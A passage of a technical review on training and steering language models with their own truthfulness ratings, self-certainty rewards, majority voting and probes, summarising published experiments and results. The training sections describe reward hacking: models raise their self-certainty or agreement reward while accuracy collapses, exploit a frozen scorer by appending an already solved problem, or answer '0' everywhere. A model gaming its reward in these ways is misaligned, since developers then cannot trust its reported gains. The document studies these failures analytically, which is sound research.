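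The theorem doesn't apply to P(True). A model can give its highest P(True) to an answer it rarely writes, and training would then move the model towards that answer instead of the majority one. He and colleagues extend their argument to several other rewards, but these depend on how confidently the model produces its answer, and they only sketch the proof. Unspoken knowledge can improve a model's answers only when the rating and the majority disagree.

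### Learning that carries over between questions

The theorem's largest omission is that all questions share the same weights, so training on one changes the answers to others. The theorem instead treats each question as if it had its own model. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, estimate that in a typical update, which combines many questions, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output. The first update of one Qwen model raised the chance of a right answer on 82% of the 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong.

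Wrong rewards do little harm if their effects point in unrelated directions. Suppose each reward has an independent probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The average update is then $1 - 2\varepsilon$ times the update from correct rewards. With 30% of rewards wrong, the average update is 40% as large but points the same way. If the errors share a direction, adding more questions doesn't remove their effect. Wilson and colleagues expect this to happen with widely held misconceptions, so these should do more harm than a model's isolated mistakes.

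The experiments used maths, where improving one skill can help with many problems. Training on factual questions may benefit less from this effect, because learning which record label represents one musician doesn't reveal another musician's label.

### Frozen and moving raters

A frozen rater is a fixed copy of the original model, so its ratings never change. The limit for accuracy therefore holds, and a developer can estimate it before training by checking how often the top-rated answer is right on questions with known answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that if the penalty also keeps measuring distance from the original model, no answer's probability falls to zero.

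He and colleagues instead measure the penalty from the current model in each round. After $k$ full updates, the odds have grown by a factor of $e^{k/\beta}$, the same as after one update with the penalty reduced to $\beta/k$. Because the starting point resets each round, the penalty limits only how fast the model changes.

A moving rater changes along with the model it rates. If the probabilities change from $p$ to $p'$ and the ratings from $r$ to $r'$, the change in the mean rating is

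$$\sum_a [p'(a)-p(a)]\,r(a) \;+\; \sum_a p'(a)\,[r'(a)-r(a)].$$

The first sum comes from choosing answers that the old rater rated higher, and the second from rating the same answers differently. On the second example question, raising the wrong answer's rating from 0.8 to 1 would lift the mean rating from 0.68 to 0.80 without changing any answers. This could happen even if nobody intended to train the rater, because the model uses the same weights for answering and rating.

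*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a moving rater whose rating is the current model's log-probability, with the penalty also reset each round. After $t$ rounds, full updates raise the original probabilities to the power $(1+1/\beta)^t$, compared with $1+t/\beta$ if the rater stays frozen. With $\beta = 1$, the powers after five rounds are 32 and 6. Both versions favour the same answer, but the moving rater concentrates probability on it much faster. The paper proves that repeated rounds can overcome a poor starting model. But it defines the optimal answer as the one the model assigns the highest probability, so the guarantee concerns consistency rather than truth.

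A majority vote also acts as a moving rater when each round uses new samples. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, point out that a model can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question. In an example of this from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated question about a wheel. If 0 wasn't the original majority answer to both questions, the theorem's first assumption had failed, probably because the habit of answering 0 had spread between questions through the shared weights.

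Freezing the rater also has a drawback. In *J-Zero* (2026), a frozen judge eventually stopped distinguishing good answers from bad ones as the model improved, while a judge that kept training could still tell them apart. That judge was a separate model with its own training objective, so improving the answering model did not automatically inflate the judge's ratings.

### Why knowledge and plausibility can look the same

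Suppose that knowledge raises the right answer's rating above the wrong one's by $k$, and that plausibility raises it by a further $s$. If the wrong answer is more plausible, $s$ is negative. Training then multiplies the odds of the right answer by

$$e^{(k+s)/\beta}.$$

When the right answer is also the more plausible one, a rating based only on knowledge ($k = 0.4$, $s = 0$) and a rating based only on plausibility ($k = 0$, $s = 0.4$) both raise the right answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.92, with $\beta = 0.2$. On a misleading question, where $s = -0.4$ and the right answer starts at 0.40, the knowledge rating raises its probability to 0.83, but the plausibility rating lowers it to 0.08. Koriat found the same kind of reversal in people's confidence.

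Suppose 80% of a test's questions are of the first kind and 20% are misleading. Accuracy starts at 56%. Training on the knowledge rating raises it to 90%, and training on the plausibility rating raises it to 75%. The 19-point gain from the plausibility rating would normally count as a success, even though that rating doesn't reflect anything the model knows.

Real ratings probably reflect both knowledge and plausibility. If $k = 0.2$ and $s = -0.3$, the rating contains some knowledge about the question, but maximizing the rating still makes the right answer less likely. Training helps on a misleading question only when $k$ is larger than the plausibility gap in favor of the wrong answer.

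## Steering experiments

Steering can raise a model's self-assessed truthfulness one question at a time, without training. Steering adds no facts about the question, so if the answer improves, the model probably already had the information it needed.

### Following the gradient of "yes"

In *Self-Control of LLM Behaviors by Compressing Suffix Gradient into Prefix Controller*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced SelfControl, an early and direct way to steer a model using its own assessment of its answer. The model answers a prompt, and the researchers add a yes-or-no question about the answer, such as whether it was happy or truthful. They then adjust the model's activations to make "yes" more likely and have the model answer again.

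The adjustment applies to what the model has stored about the prompt. As a model reads, each layer saves two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which later tokens use through attention. Let $H$ stand for all the keys and values of the prompt. The score of an answer $a$ is

$$S(a,H) = \sigma\big(\log P(\text{Yes} \mid a,H) - \log P(\text{No} \mid a,H)\big) = \frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid a,H)}{P(\text{Yes} \mid a,H) + P(\text{No} \mid a,H)}.$$

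If the added question asks about truth, this is the two-option version of P(True).

In each round, the model writes several answers using the current activations $H_i$, and the one with the highest score becomes $a_i$. SelfControl then computes the gradient of the score, which shows how a small change to each number in $H_i$ would affect it, and moves the activations in the direction that raises the score:

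$$H_{i+1} = H_i + \gamma\,\nabla_H S(a_i, H_i).$$

To choose the step size $\gamma$, the method tries a step, generates a new answer and scores it. If the score hasn't risen enough, it tries another step size. This search made the model about nine times slower in Cai and colleagues' timings.

Because the answer is held fixed, the gradient points towards the change that would make the model rate that answer more highly, which need not lead to a better answer. If "BMW" is the best-rated sample for the Volvo B58 question, the gradient points towards whatever makes "BMW" look more correct. Since $H$ represents the question, one such change might make the model treat the question as one about the engine.

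Scoring a new answer doesn't fully solve this problem, because in the formula the rating also depends on the altered activations. So SelfControl has a moving rater, and its score can rise without the answer improving. A simple safeguard is to rate the new answer using the original activations. Cai and colleagues did this when collecting examples for a faster version of SelfControl, which learns to imitate the steered activations. They kept an example only if its final answer scored higher than the first one under the original activations. But their truthfulness test used the slower version.

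The gradient may not be necessary. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues replaced it with a random vector and still searched for the step size that gave the best self-rating. They measured the toxicity of the resulting text with a separate program. On Llama 2 7B, toxicity fell from 0.440 to 0.285 with the gradient and to 0.264 with random vectors. On Mistral 7B, it fell from 0.427 to 0.282 with the gradient and to 0.296 with random vectors.

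Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from disturbing the model in several ways and keeping a result that it rates highly, which resembles best-of-n selection. An outside program agreed with the models' toxicity ratings, which is good evidence that those ratings were useful. But a model can often recognize an insult from the text alone, while recognizing a factual error requires knowing the fact.

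### City statements and arithmetic

To test truthfulness, Cai and colleagues used Marks and Tegmark's statements about which country a city is in, along with negated versions of them. They gave Llama 2 13B two labelled examples and asked it to label a new statement as true or false. They took only one gradient step instead of repeating the process. They compared SelfControl with a contrast vector, which steers the model using the difference between its activations on two opposing prompts. The table shows the percentage of statements the model labelled correctly.

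| Statements | No steering | Contrast vector | SelfControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.7 | 95.5 | 97.7 |
| Negated | 55.8 | 50.4 | 55.9 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the ordinary statements, where truth and plausibility agree. "Paris is in France", for example, is true, likely as text, and widely believed. On negated statements, where truth and likely wording differ, the gain was only 0.1 points. A rating based on likely wording would produce this pattern. But the model was already close to guessing on negated statements, so it may have had trouble with the word "not". In that case, even a rating that drew on knowledge might not have helped.

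The improvement on ordinary statements is also hard to interpret. The model's output was a verdict of "true" or "false", so the added question asked it to judge its own verdict. If the model was slightly biased toward one answer, steering could have corrected that bias without bringing out any knowledge about cities, much as subtracting a constant did in Villuri and colleagues' experiment.

The result may also depend on the step size. Cai and colleagues report that larger steps rearranged the activations for negated statements and improved the model's accuracy on them. The test had no misleading questions and no rival answers to choose between, so it can't show whether following a self-rating would correct a common misconception or make the model more committed to it.

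SelfControl also raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on school maths problems from 26.6% to 37.3%. In one example, the model had correctly worked out that a program had 60, 180 and 126 downloads in successive months, but added them up to 466. After steering, it got the correct total, 366, so it clearly could solve the problem. But prompting the model to reason step by step raised accuracy to 35.0% without steering, so much of the gain may have come from more careful working.

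### Directions learned from labelled answers

Later steering work has mostly taken its directions from labelled or contrasting examples rather than from the gradient of a self-rating. No one seems to have tested SelfControl's gradient on misleading factual questions yet.

The best-known method that uses labels is inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, describe how it works. Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, which carry out attention in parallel. Researchers train a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, and select the heads whose probes do best. For each selected head, they subtract its average activation for false answers, $\mu_-$, from its average for true ones, $\mu_+$. They then add a multiple of the difference while the model writes:

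$$h' = h + \varepsilon\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Unlike SelfControl, this method uses outside information about which answers are true. That information covers only the training questions, so whether the direction helps with a new question depends on what the direction represents.

Zhan and colleagues give examples in which inference-time intervention didn't help. Asked which fruit Adam and Eve ate according to the Bible, Qwen 2.5 7B said it was an apple, both with and without the intervention, though the Bible doesn't name the fruit. Asked for the name of the villainous Gremlin (Stripe), the unsteered model declined to comment, but the steered one invented a villain called Harry Futterman. Steering intended to bring out truth can therefore replace an admission of ignorance with a plausible error.

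Zhan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the advantages of their way of selecting heads. On truthfulness tests, their method beat inference-time intervention by a relative 20% on average. They fitted the method on one part of TruthfulQA and tested it on another, so some of the gain could come from learning what this benchmark's true answers have in common.

### Why the reported gains shrank

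In its original tests, inference-time intervention raised the TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, by 32.6 points from a baseline of 32.5%. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) reports this gain and re-evaluates 15 methods for making models more truthful as they generate text. Newer models start much higher. Without any of these methods, Llama 3 8B scored 61.1% and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 76.1%.

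Sun studied one method in particular detail, a small trained network called an adapter that adjusts the model's token probabilities. In an ordinary evaluation, the adapter appeared to improve Llama's score by 7.5 points. Under stricter conditions, on all 817 questions, it lowered the score by 2.0 points, a change small enough to be chance. Sun identifies five influences on the results:

- Some training data overlapped with the test. When the adapter learned from a different dataset, the gain fell from 7.5 points to 1.0.
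- Other language models judged the answers, and they disagreed. Depending on the judge and its instructions, the adapter gained 1 point, lost 3 or lost 21.
- Adding a little randomness to the model's ordinary output gained 2 points on the same 100 questions where the adapter gained 1.
- The adapter changed how long the answers were and how often the model refused. Leaving out refusals turned its 1-point gain into a loss of 2.2 points.
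- Even with 817 questions, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 4.8 points or more.

The evidence about overlap is inconsistent, because training with about the same overlap lowered the score by 1.5 points in another experiment. The study's precision was also limited, so it could have missed real improvements of a few points.

The re-evaluation of inference-time intervention is weaker still. Sun tested the method on only 100 questions. The best setting produced 56 answers that were both truthful and informative, compared with 59 for the unsteered model. This doesn't show that the method is harmful, but there is no sign of a gain close to the original one.

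A model can avoid saying anything false by saying very little, so the measure should count only answers that are both truthful and informative. Another method, contrastive decoding, subtracts a weaker model's token scores from the main model's. As Sun increased the method's strength, the share of truthful answers rose from 84% to 93%, but the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%. The share that were both fell from 66% to 40%.

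The table compares the adapter with two methods that use only prompts. In self-critique, the model criticizes and revises its answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, it reasons in writing before answering. HaluEval tests whether models make up answers, and TriviaQA tests factual recall.

| Model and method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no help | 61.1 | 36.6 | 75.6 |
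| Adapter | 59.1 | 30.8 | 74.2 |
| Self-critique | 64.1 | 37.0 | 75.3 |
| Chain of thought | 73.0 | 56.0 | 81.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no help | 76.1 | 39.0 | 62.8 |
| Adapter | 80.0 | 38.5 | 62.0 |
| Self-critique | 82.0 | 69.5 | 63.7 |
| Chain of thought | 75.5 | 68.5 | 78.8 |

Chain of thought helped in five of the six comparisons, although it slightly lowered Qwen's score on TruthfulQA. Longer answers don't explain the gains, because Llama scored 75.0% on TruthfulQA when asked to think briefly, with answers less than half as long as its usual ones. But Llama's chain-of-thought result on TruthfulQA comes from 200 questions, and results from small samples can be unreliable. For example, the gain from self-critique was 12 points on 100 questions but only 3.1 on all 817.

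In one of Sun's comparisons, explicit self-assessment added no measurable benefit. Llama scored 73.5% on the 200 questions whether it criticized its answer before revising it or rewrote the answer without criticizing it first, so the benefit seems to have come from another attempt at the question. None of Sun's methods maximizes a self-rating, so the study doesn't test SelfControl directly, but it does show that a gain of 3 to 6 points on a truthfulness test, like SelfControl's, needs careful checking.

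### Changing whether a model stands by its answer

The most revealing steering experiment for self-ratings tests retraction, where a model withdraws an answer it has just given. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) collected mistakes that a model should have been able to recognize. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. Yang and Jia asked the model separately where Clinton was born, and kept the mistake only if the reply contradicted the original answer. They then gave the model the original question and answer and let it continue writing.

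Models rarely withdrew these answers. Llama 3.1 8B withdrew 26% of the wrong answers to questions about professions and birthplaces, and two other models withdrew 11% and 13%. Yang and Jia trained probes on true and false answers from unrelated datasets. The probes predicted whether the model would withdraw an answer better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. This fits Lu's finding that directions learned from truth labels can follow endorsement.

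Yang and Jia therefore treat the reading as a measure of the model's belief at that moment. To change it, they took the difference between average activations for right and wrong answers in the unrelated datasets, $v$, and added or subtracted a multiple of it at the last token of the answer:

$$h' = h \pm \alpha v.$$

The table shows how often Llama withdrew its answers with steering and in two comparisons without it. Yang and Jia report the share of wrong answers withdrawn and the share of withdrawals that were justified. The figures for right answers can be calculated from these because half of the test answers were right.

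| Condition | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 26% | 3% |
| Belief lowered | 93% | 87% |
| Belief raised | 1% | 0% |
| The word "is" added after the answer | 57% | 12% |
| Fine-tuned on labelled answers | 85% | 24% |

Lowering belief made the model withdraw almost all of its answers, while raising it had the opposite effect. Neither made the model much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Raising belief also stopped the model from making most of the corrections it would otherwise have made, although it could answer the relevant questions correctly in a separate conversation. This is strong evidence that a model can come to endorse more of its answers without making better use of what it knows.

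Adding the word "is" worked better than steering. Llama usually stopped right after giving a name, and the extra word forced it to write something about the person, possibly that they came from somewhere else. On a second set of questions, about the children of named parents, the extra word made no real difference. Fine-tuning separated right from wrong answers best, but it used labels from the same kind of question.

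These results don't rule out more selective steering. Yang and Jia added the same vector to every answer, which is like adding a constant to every rating. SelfControl computes a new gradient for each question, so it could in principle affect right and wrong answers differently.

Lowering a model's belief at the right point can help it correct mistakes in maths. Yang and Jia took 188 problems that Llama had solved wrongly and had GPT-4.1 mark the first mistake in each solution. When they lowered Llama's belief just before and at the mistake, it reached the right final answer in 37.8% of cases. Raising its belief there led to the right answer in 17.6%, so some of the improvement probably came from simply disturbing the model. The method also needed another model to find the mistake, which is much of what a self-rating would have to do.

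### Honesty about a mistaken belief

Steering can also make models more honest, meaning they state what they believe. The MASK benchmark measures honesty separately from accuracy. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) explain in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* that the benchmark first uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes, then puts the model under pressure to say something false and checks whether its statement matches the earlier belief.

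A model can therefore be honest and wrong. Suppose a model mistakenly believes that BMW made the Volvo B58, and a prompt pressures it to name Scania. If it still answers "BMW", it counts as honest. Steering it to state its beliefs more reliably would also make it give this wrong answer more reliably.

Góral and colleagues steered models using the difference in activations between honest and dishonest prompts. They applied the steering across the layers, most strongly in the middle ones. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's honesty score from 20.8% to 38.0%. In six of seven models, the method scored higher than both no steering and single-layer steering. In the seventh, Mistral 7B, it raised the score from 18.9% to 32.9%, but single-layer steering raised it to 40.7%.

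Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, obtained higher scores with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They learned an honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in some code, and then either admitted it or tried to hide it. Let $\hat v$ be this direction, scaled to length 1, and let $\rho = h \cdot \hat v$ measure how far a token's activations lie along it. If $\rho$ falls below a boundary $m$, the method moves the activations to a target value $s$:

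$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat v.$$

The steering method described by Herbster and colleagues alters tokens only when they fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. It raised the model's MASK honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%, but lowered its accuracy on the MMLU exam from 82.2% to 65.8%. According to Herbster and colleagues, many tokens in ordinary exam questions fell on the dishonest side, so the method altered them when there was nothing to correct. A gentler version, which made smaller changes near the boundary, reached 75.5% on MASK and 78.9% on MMLU. Improving a model's honesty can therefore come with less accurate answers.

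The honesty direction also worked after further training changed the model. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice produced emergent misalignment and lowered the MASK score to 46.2%. Steering with the direction from the original model raised the score to 79.4%. Herbster and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction, but Sturgeon and colleagues found that the truth direction in a misaligned Llama model changed considerably. The two results are compatible because honesty and truth may have different directions, and a vector that only partly matches the current direction can still steer a model.

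## Training experiments

Steering affects one answer at a time, but training changes a model's weights. Rewarding a self-rating can therefore affect every later answer, including answers to questions outside the training data.

### Preferences from P(True)

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues made an early attempt to train models on their own truthfulness ratings, using Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B, which are now very old. The model writes several answers to each question and gives each one a P(True) rating. The top-rated answers are then treated as preferred to the rest. For biographies, GPT-3.5 first splits each text into separate claims. The model rates each claim, and the biography's rating is the average.

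A method called direct preference optimization then trains the model on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. If $p_0$ is the original model and $p$ the trained one, it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}\right).$$

The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Only the order of the two ratings matters, and the ratings stay fixed during training.

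Zhang and colleagues tried two raters, the original model and a version trained to judge whether answers were true. To train the second, they sampled answers to about 82,000 questions from Wikipedia and a collection of multiple-choice tasks, then labeled each answer true or false by checking it against a reference answer. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, in percent, and includes a variant that preferred the most common answer instead of the best-rated one.

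| Training | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Written answers: truthful | Written answers: truthful and informative | Biography claims that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 50.4 | 39.0 | 40.5 |
| Most common answer | 42.5 | 44.4 | 42.3 | – |
| P(True), original model as rater | 43.2 | 44.5 | 41.1 | 42.7 |
| P(True), rater trained on checked answers | 44.1 | 55.1 | 53.4 | 46.5 |

When the original model was the rater, the trained model's written answers were truthful less often than before training. The share that were both truthful and informative rose slightly because the model gave fewer uninformative answers. Training on agreement, which means preferring the most common answer, had almost the same effect, so P(True) seems to have added little here. It added more on the older Llama 7B, where 41.5% of answers were truthful and informative after training on P(True), compared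 with 31.8% after training on agreement.

The big improvement in Llama 2's written answers came from the rater trained on checked answers. Those answers came from other datasets, so the rater must have learned something that carried over to TruthfulQA. But the checked answers also gave the rater outside information about what is true, so this version doesn't depend on self-assessment alone.

The raters also differed in how well they ranked a right answer option above a random wrong one. On TruthfulQA, the AUC was 0.51 for the original model and 0.59 for the trained rater. On CommonsenseQA, which has fewer misleading questions, the figures were 0.80 and 0.85. Oddly, a rater close to guessing on TruthfulQA raised multiple-choice accuracy by 14 points. It may have been better at ranking the model's own answers than the benchmark's options, or the gain may have come partly from a change in style.

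In biographies, the original rater improved accuracy by making the model leave claims out. Correct claims per biography fell from 8.8 to 8.5 on average, and wrong claims fell from 12.7 to 11.2. With the trained rater, both rose, to 12.1 correct claims and 14.4 wrong ones.

### Rewarding certainty

Much of the later work doesn't ask the model about truth at all. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards a model for being certain as it writes. For an answer of $L$ tokens, its self-certainty is

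$$C = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \text{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{L\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{v \in V} \log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big),$$

where $V$ is the set of all tokens, $U$ gives each of them the same probability, and $p_t$ is the model's distribution at token $t$. The score is zero if the model considers every token equally likely, and it grows as the probabilities become more uneven. The token that the model actually writes gets no special weight in the formula. Self-certainty is therefore not a self-rating, and its connection to truth is even less direct.

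Intuitor samples seven answers to a question and compares their scores. If $C_i$ is the score of answer $i$, training raises or lowers that answer's probability according to

$$A_i = \frac{C_i - \text{mean}(C_1,\dots,C_7)}{\text{standard deviation}(C_1,\dots,C_7)}.$$

Zhao and colleagues used this method, which they call Intuitor, to train Qwen 2.5 3B on 7,500 maths problems. The model's accuracy on a standard maths test rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. Training on the true answers or on the majority vote instead raised it to 63.6%. On a programming test, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on the true maths answers lowered it to 8.5%.

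Some of these gains probably came from learning to answer in a usable form. The smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 0.2% of school maths problems right at first because it wrote repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts. After training with Intuitor, it got 71.1% right. It is unlikely to have learned all that arithmetic from its own certainty. But the reward carried some useful information, since random rewards made the 3B model much worse.

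Intuitor uses certainty only to choose among sampled answers. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to raise its certainty score directly, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Direct training can make the probabilities more uneven at every token, whatever the text is, so the model can raise its score without finding a better answer.

A frozen copy of the original model was also easy to exploit as a scorer. After about 100 updates, the model learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its average certainty. Its answers suddenly became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scorer changed along with the model, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents such exploitation. Other researchers have since found that updating the scorer doesn't always prevent collapse.

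### Early gains and later decline

He and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on about 17,000 maths problems, rewarding answers that agreed with the majority. On three sets of competition problems, the model at first matched, and sometimes beat, one trained on the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They varied the randomness of the samples, the number of samples, the batch size and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

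They also compared five rewards, which failed in different ways:

- Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data.
- Rewarding an answer's total probability made answers too short, since each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1.
- Rewarding low average entropy or high average log-probability led to repetition. A phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict.

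Of the five rewards, He et al. compared only majority voting with training on true answers, so they don't show that the other four matched training on true answers early on.

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) saw an even sharper decline when they trained Qwen3 1.7B with Intuitor's reward, using a scorer that changed along with the model throughout. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.4% to zero.

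In one problem, the model worked out that 284/2 = 142, then repeatedly listed and checked the divisors without including 142. Its self-certainty on this problem rose from 93.7 at its most accurate checkpoint to 101.6 at the end of training. Rechecking the same list made the text more predictable but didn't correct the error.

Lu and colleagues also use a simple example to show how a single question can improve and then get worse. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.80, the right answer with probability 0.19, and another wrong answer with probability 0.01. The right answer scores one point higher than the common wrong answer, and the rare wrong answer scores two points higher. If $\theta$ measures how far training has gone, playing the role of $1/\beta$ in the earlier formula, the probability of the right answer is

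$$\frac{0.19\,e^{\theta}}{0.80 + 0.19\,e^{\theta} + 0.01\,e^{2\theta}}.$$

The probability of the right answer rises from 0.19 to a peak of 0.52 at $\theta \approx 2.2$, falls to 0.25 at $\theta = 4$, and then approaches zero. Training first moves probability from the common wrong answer to the right one, and later to the rare wrong answer with the highest score. A researcher who stopped at $\theta = 2$ would report a large gain, even though more training on the same reward eventually eliminates the right answer.

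### Single problems and small datasets

According to the sharpening theorem, repeated training on majority votes makes a model settle on its original majority answer to each question. He et al. looked for a similar effect using average log-probability per token as the reward. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on 25 maths problems, one at a time, for 100 rounds each. In 22 cases the model's default answer stayed right or stayed wrong. Two answers went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong.

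In the two corrected cases, the sample with the highest reward was usually right even though the default answer was wrong, so the reward may have brought out knowledge the model had but did not express.

Training on one problem can also help with others. He et al. picked six problems where the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong and trained the model on each separately. The training mostly reinforced wrong answers, yet the model's answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. Training directly on those two problems had also corrected them, so the model's certainty already tended to favour the right answer there. Training on wrong answers seems to have made the model follow its certainty more closely in general, which helps on problems where certainty favours the right answer.

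Dataset size also affects whether training collapses. When He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on random samples of the maths problems, 32 or 128 problems didn't lead to collapse, but 512 or more did. They repeated the runs with three different random samples, and the runs on 32 problems never collapsed while those on 512 always did. The model's output distribution moved about twice as far from the original with 512 problems as with 32. Training on the 40 problems of one competition test improved accuracy on that test and on another.

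In a more extreme experiment, they chose 32 problems whose majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, but accuracy on two other tests had improved. A model rewarded for wrong answers can therefore improve on other problems, at least in maths.

Large-scale collapse goes beyond what the theorem predicts. In one of He and colleagues' runs with majority voting, the share of rewards that matched the true ones fell almost to zero. If the model had only settled on its original majority answers, it would still have been right wherever the majority was right. Something must have changed those majorities, probably a way of answering that spread from some questions to others, like the small Qwen model's habit of answering 0. This would also explain why small datasets are safer, since training on them changes the model's overall behaviour less.

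Among seven models, those that lasted longer under majority-vote training before collapsing also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse as a quick test of which model to train. They describe the test as needing no true answers, but they define collapse as the step where fewer than 1% of rewards match the true ones, and measuring that requires true answers.

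### Answers the model can check

One experiment by He and colleagues comes closer to optimizing a self-rating. In the Countdown task, the model has to write an expression that combines given numbers to reach a target. It then judges whether its expression is correct, and that judgment is used as the reward.

Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model found wrong answers that it accepted. They then recovered, and the model's true accuracy kept rising throughout. Self-verification worked much better than rewarding log-probability. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 1.7B started above 60% accuracy and ended above 80% with either of two verdict prompts. The base version improved with only one of them.

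He and colleagues classify this as an external reward because arithmetic decides whether an expression is right. The model still does the checking, but it can work through the numbers in front of it, which is much easier than finding the expression. The Volvo B58 question contains nothing to calculate, so to judge "BMW", the model has to recall who made the bus, the same fact it needed to answer. A model's own verdicts can therefore be a good training target when checking is easier than answering, but checking may not be easier for factual recall.

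### More selective use of certainty

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by rewarding certainty only when several comparisons agree. Their method sorts an answer's tokens from most to least certain and averages their certainty in ten 100-token windows spread across this ranking. One answer beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the other eligible answers to the same question, and 0 otherwise. The method ignores answers shorter than 550 tokens and questions where every eligible answer earns the same reward.

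The table shows average percent accuracy on 12 maths and science tests. The selective method's figures come from the end of training, while those for the other trained models come from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Self-certainty | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
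| Selective certainty | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| True answers | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

On both Qwen models, selective certainty did better than training on the true answers. Certainty can't be a better guide to correctness than the correct answers themselves, so the method must also help in some other way. Ignoring short answers might favour careful working, but this can't be the whole explanation. In one comparison by Lu and colleagues, adding only the length rule to Intuitor raised final accuracy from 62.7% to 65.2%, while the full method reached 72.7%.

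Simply rewarding the two most certain answers to each question raised accuracy to a peak of 75.9%, but it then fell to 6.1%. The voting rules therefore seem to improve stability, but the selective run on these problems lasted only 115 steps. The most stable run in He et al. took about 1,000 steps to collapse, so it is too early to say that selective certainty avoids collapse.

Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data Approximates More*, combine self-certainty with a small supply of verified reasoning. Their method, HyTuning, checks whether each step of the model's reasoning makes its final answer more likely. For an answer $a$ reached after $T$ steps, where $o_{\le t}$ is the reasoning up to step $t$, it computes

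$$G = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\; \log p(a \mid q, o_{\le t}) - \log p(a \mid q, o_{\le t-1})\big).$$

Training on a question relies more on imitating the verified reasoning when $G$ is low and more on self-certainty when $G$ is high. For questions without verified reasoning, training uses self-certainty alone.

A high $G$ doesn't guarantee good reasoning, because each step can add support for a wrong answer. When four experts judged the reasoning without seeing the scores, the conclusions they considered poorly supported were concentrated at low values of $G$, but higher values didn't consistently mean better reasoning.

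With little verified data, HyTuning raised Qwen 2.5 3B's average accuracy on three specialist tests and the MMLU exam from 39.8% to 54.1%. Training on self-certainty alone raised it to 49.4%, and rewarding correct answers raised it to 49.2%. With all the verified data, accuracy reached 57.0% from rewarding correct answers and 56.7% from HyTuning. Self-certainty was therefore most useful as a supplement when there were few verified answers.

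### Probes as rewards

The work on hidden knowledge suggests rewarding what a probe reads instead of what the model says about its answers. Researchers at the company Goodfire tested this on factual errors in long texts. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, describe a procedure with five main steps:

1. Gemma 3 12B writes long answers to questions about subjects such as law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picks out the factual claims and checks them using web search.
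2. Two probes learn from these results. One finds the claims in a text, and the other estimates whether each claim is false.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, a separate prompt asks the model to keep, retract or correct it.
4. Gemini grades a sample of the replies, and two more probes learn to predict its grades for retractions and corrections. These probes then supply the reward, reading the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The frozen model also scores each reply for clarity and relevance.
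5. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write replies that earn a high reward.

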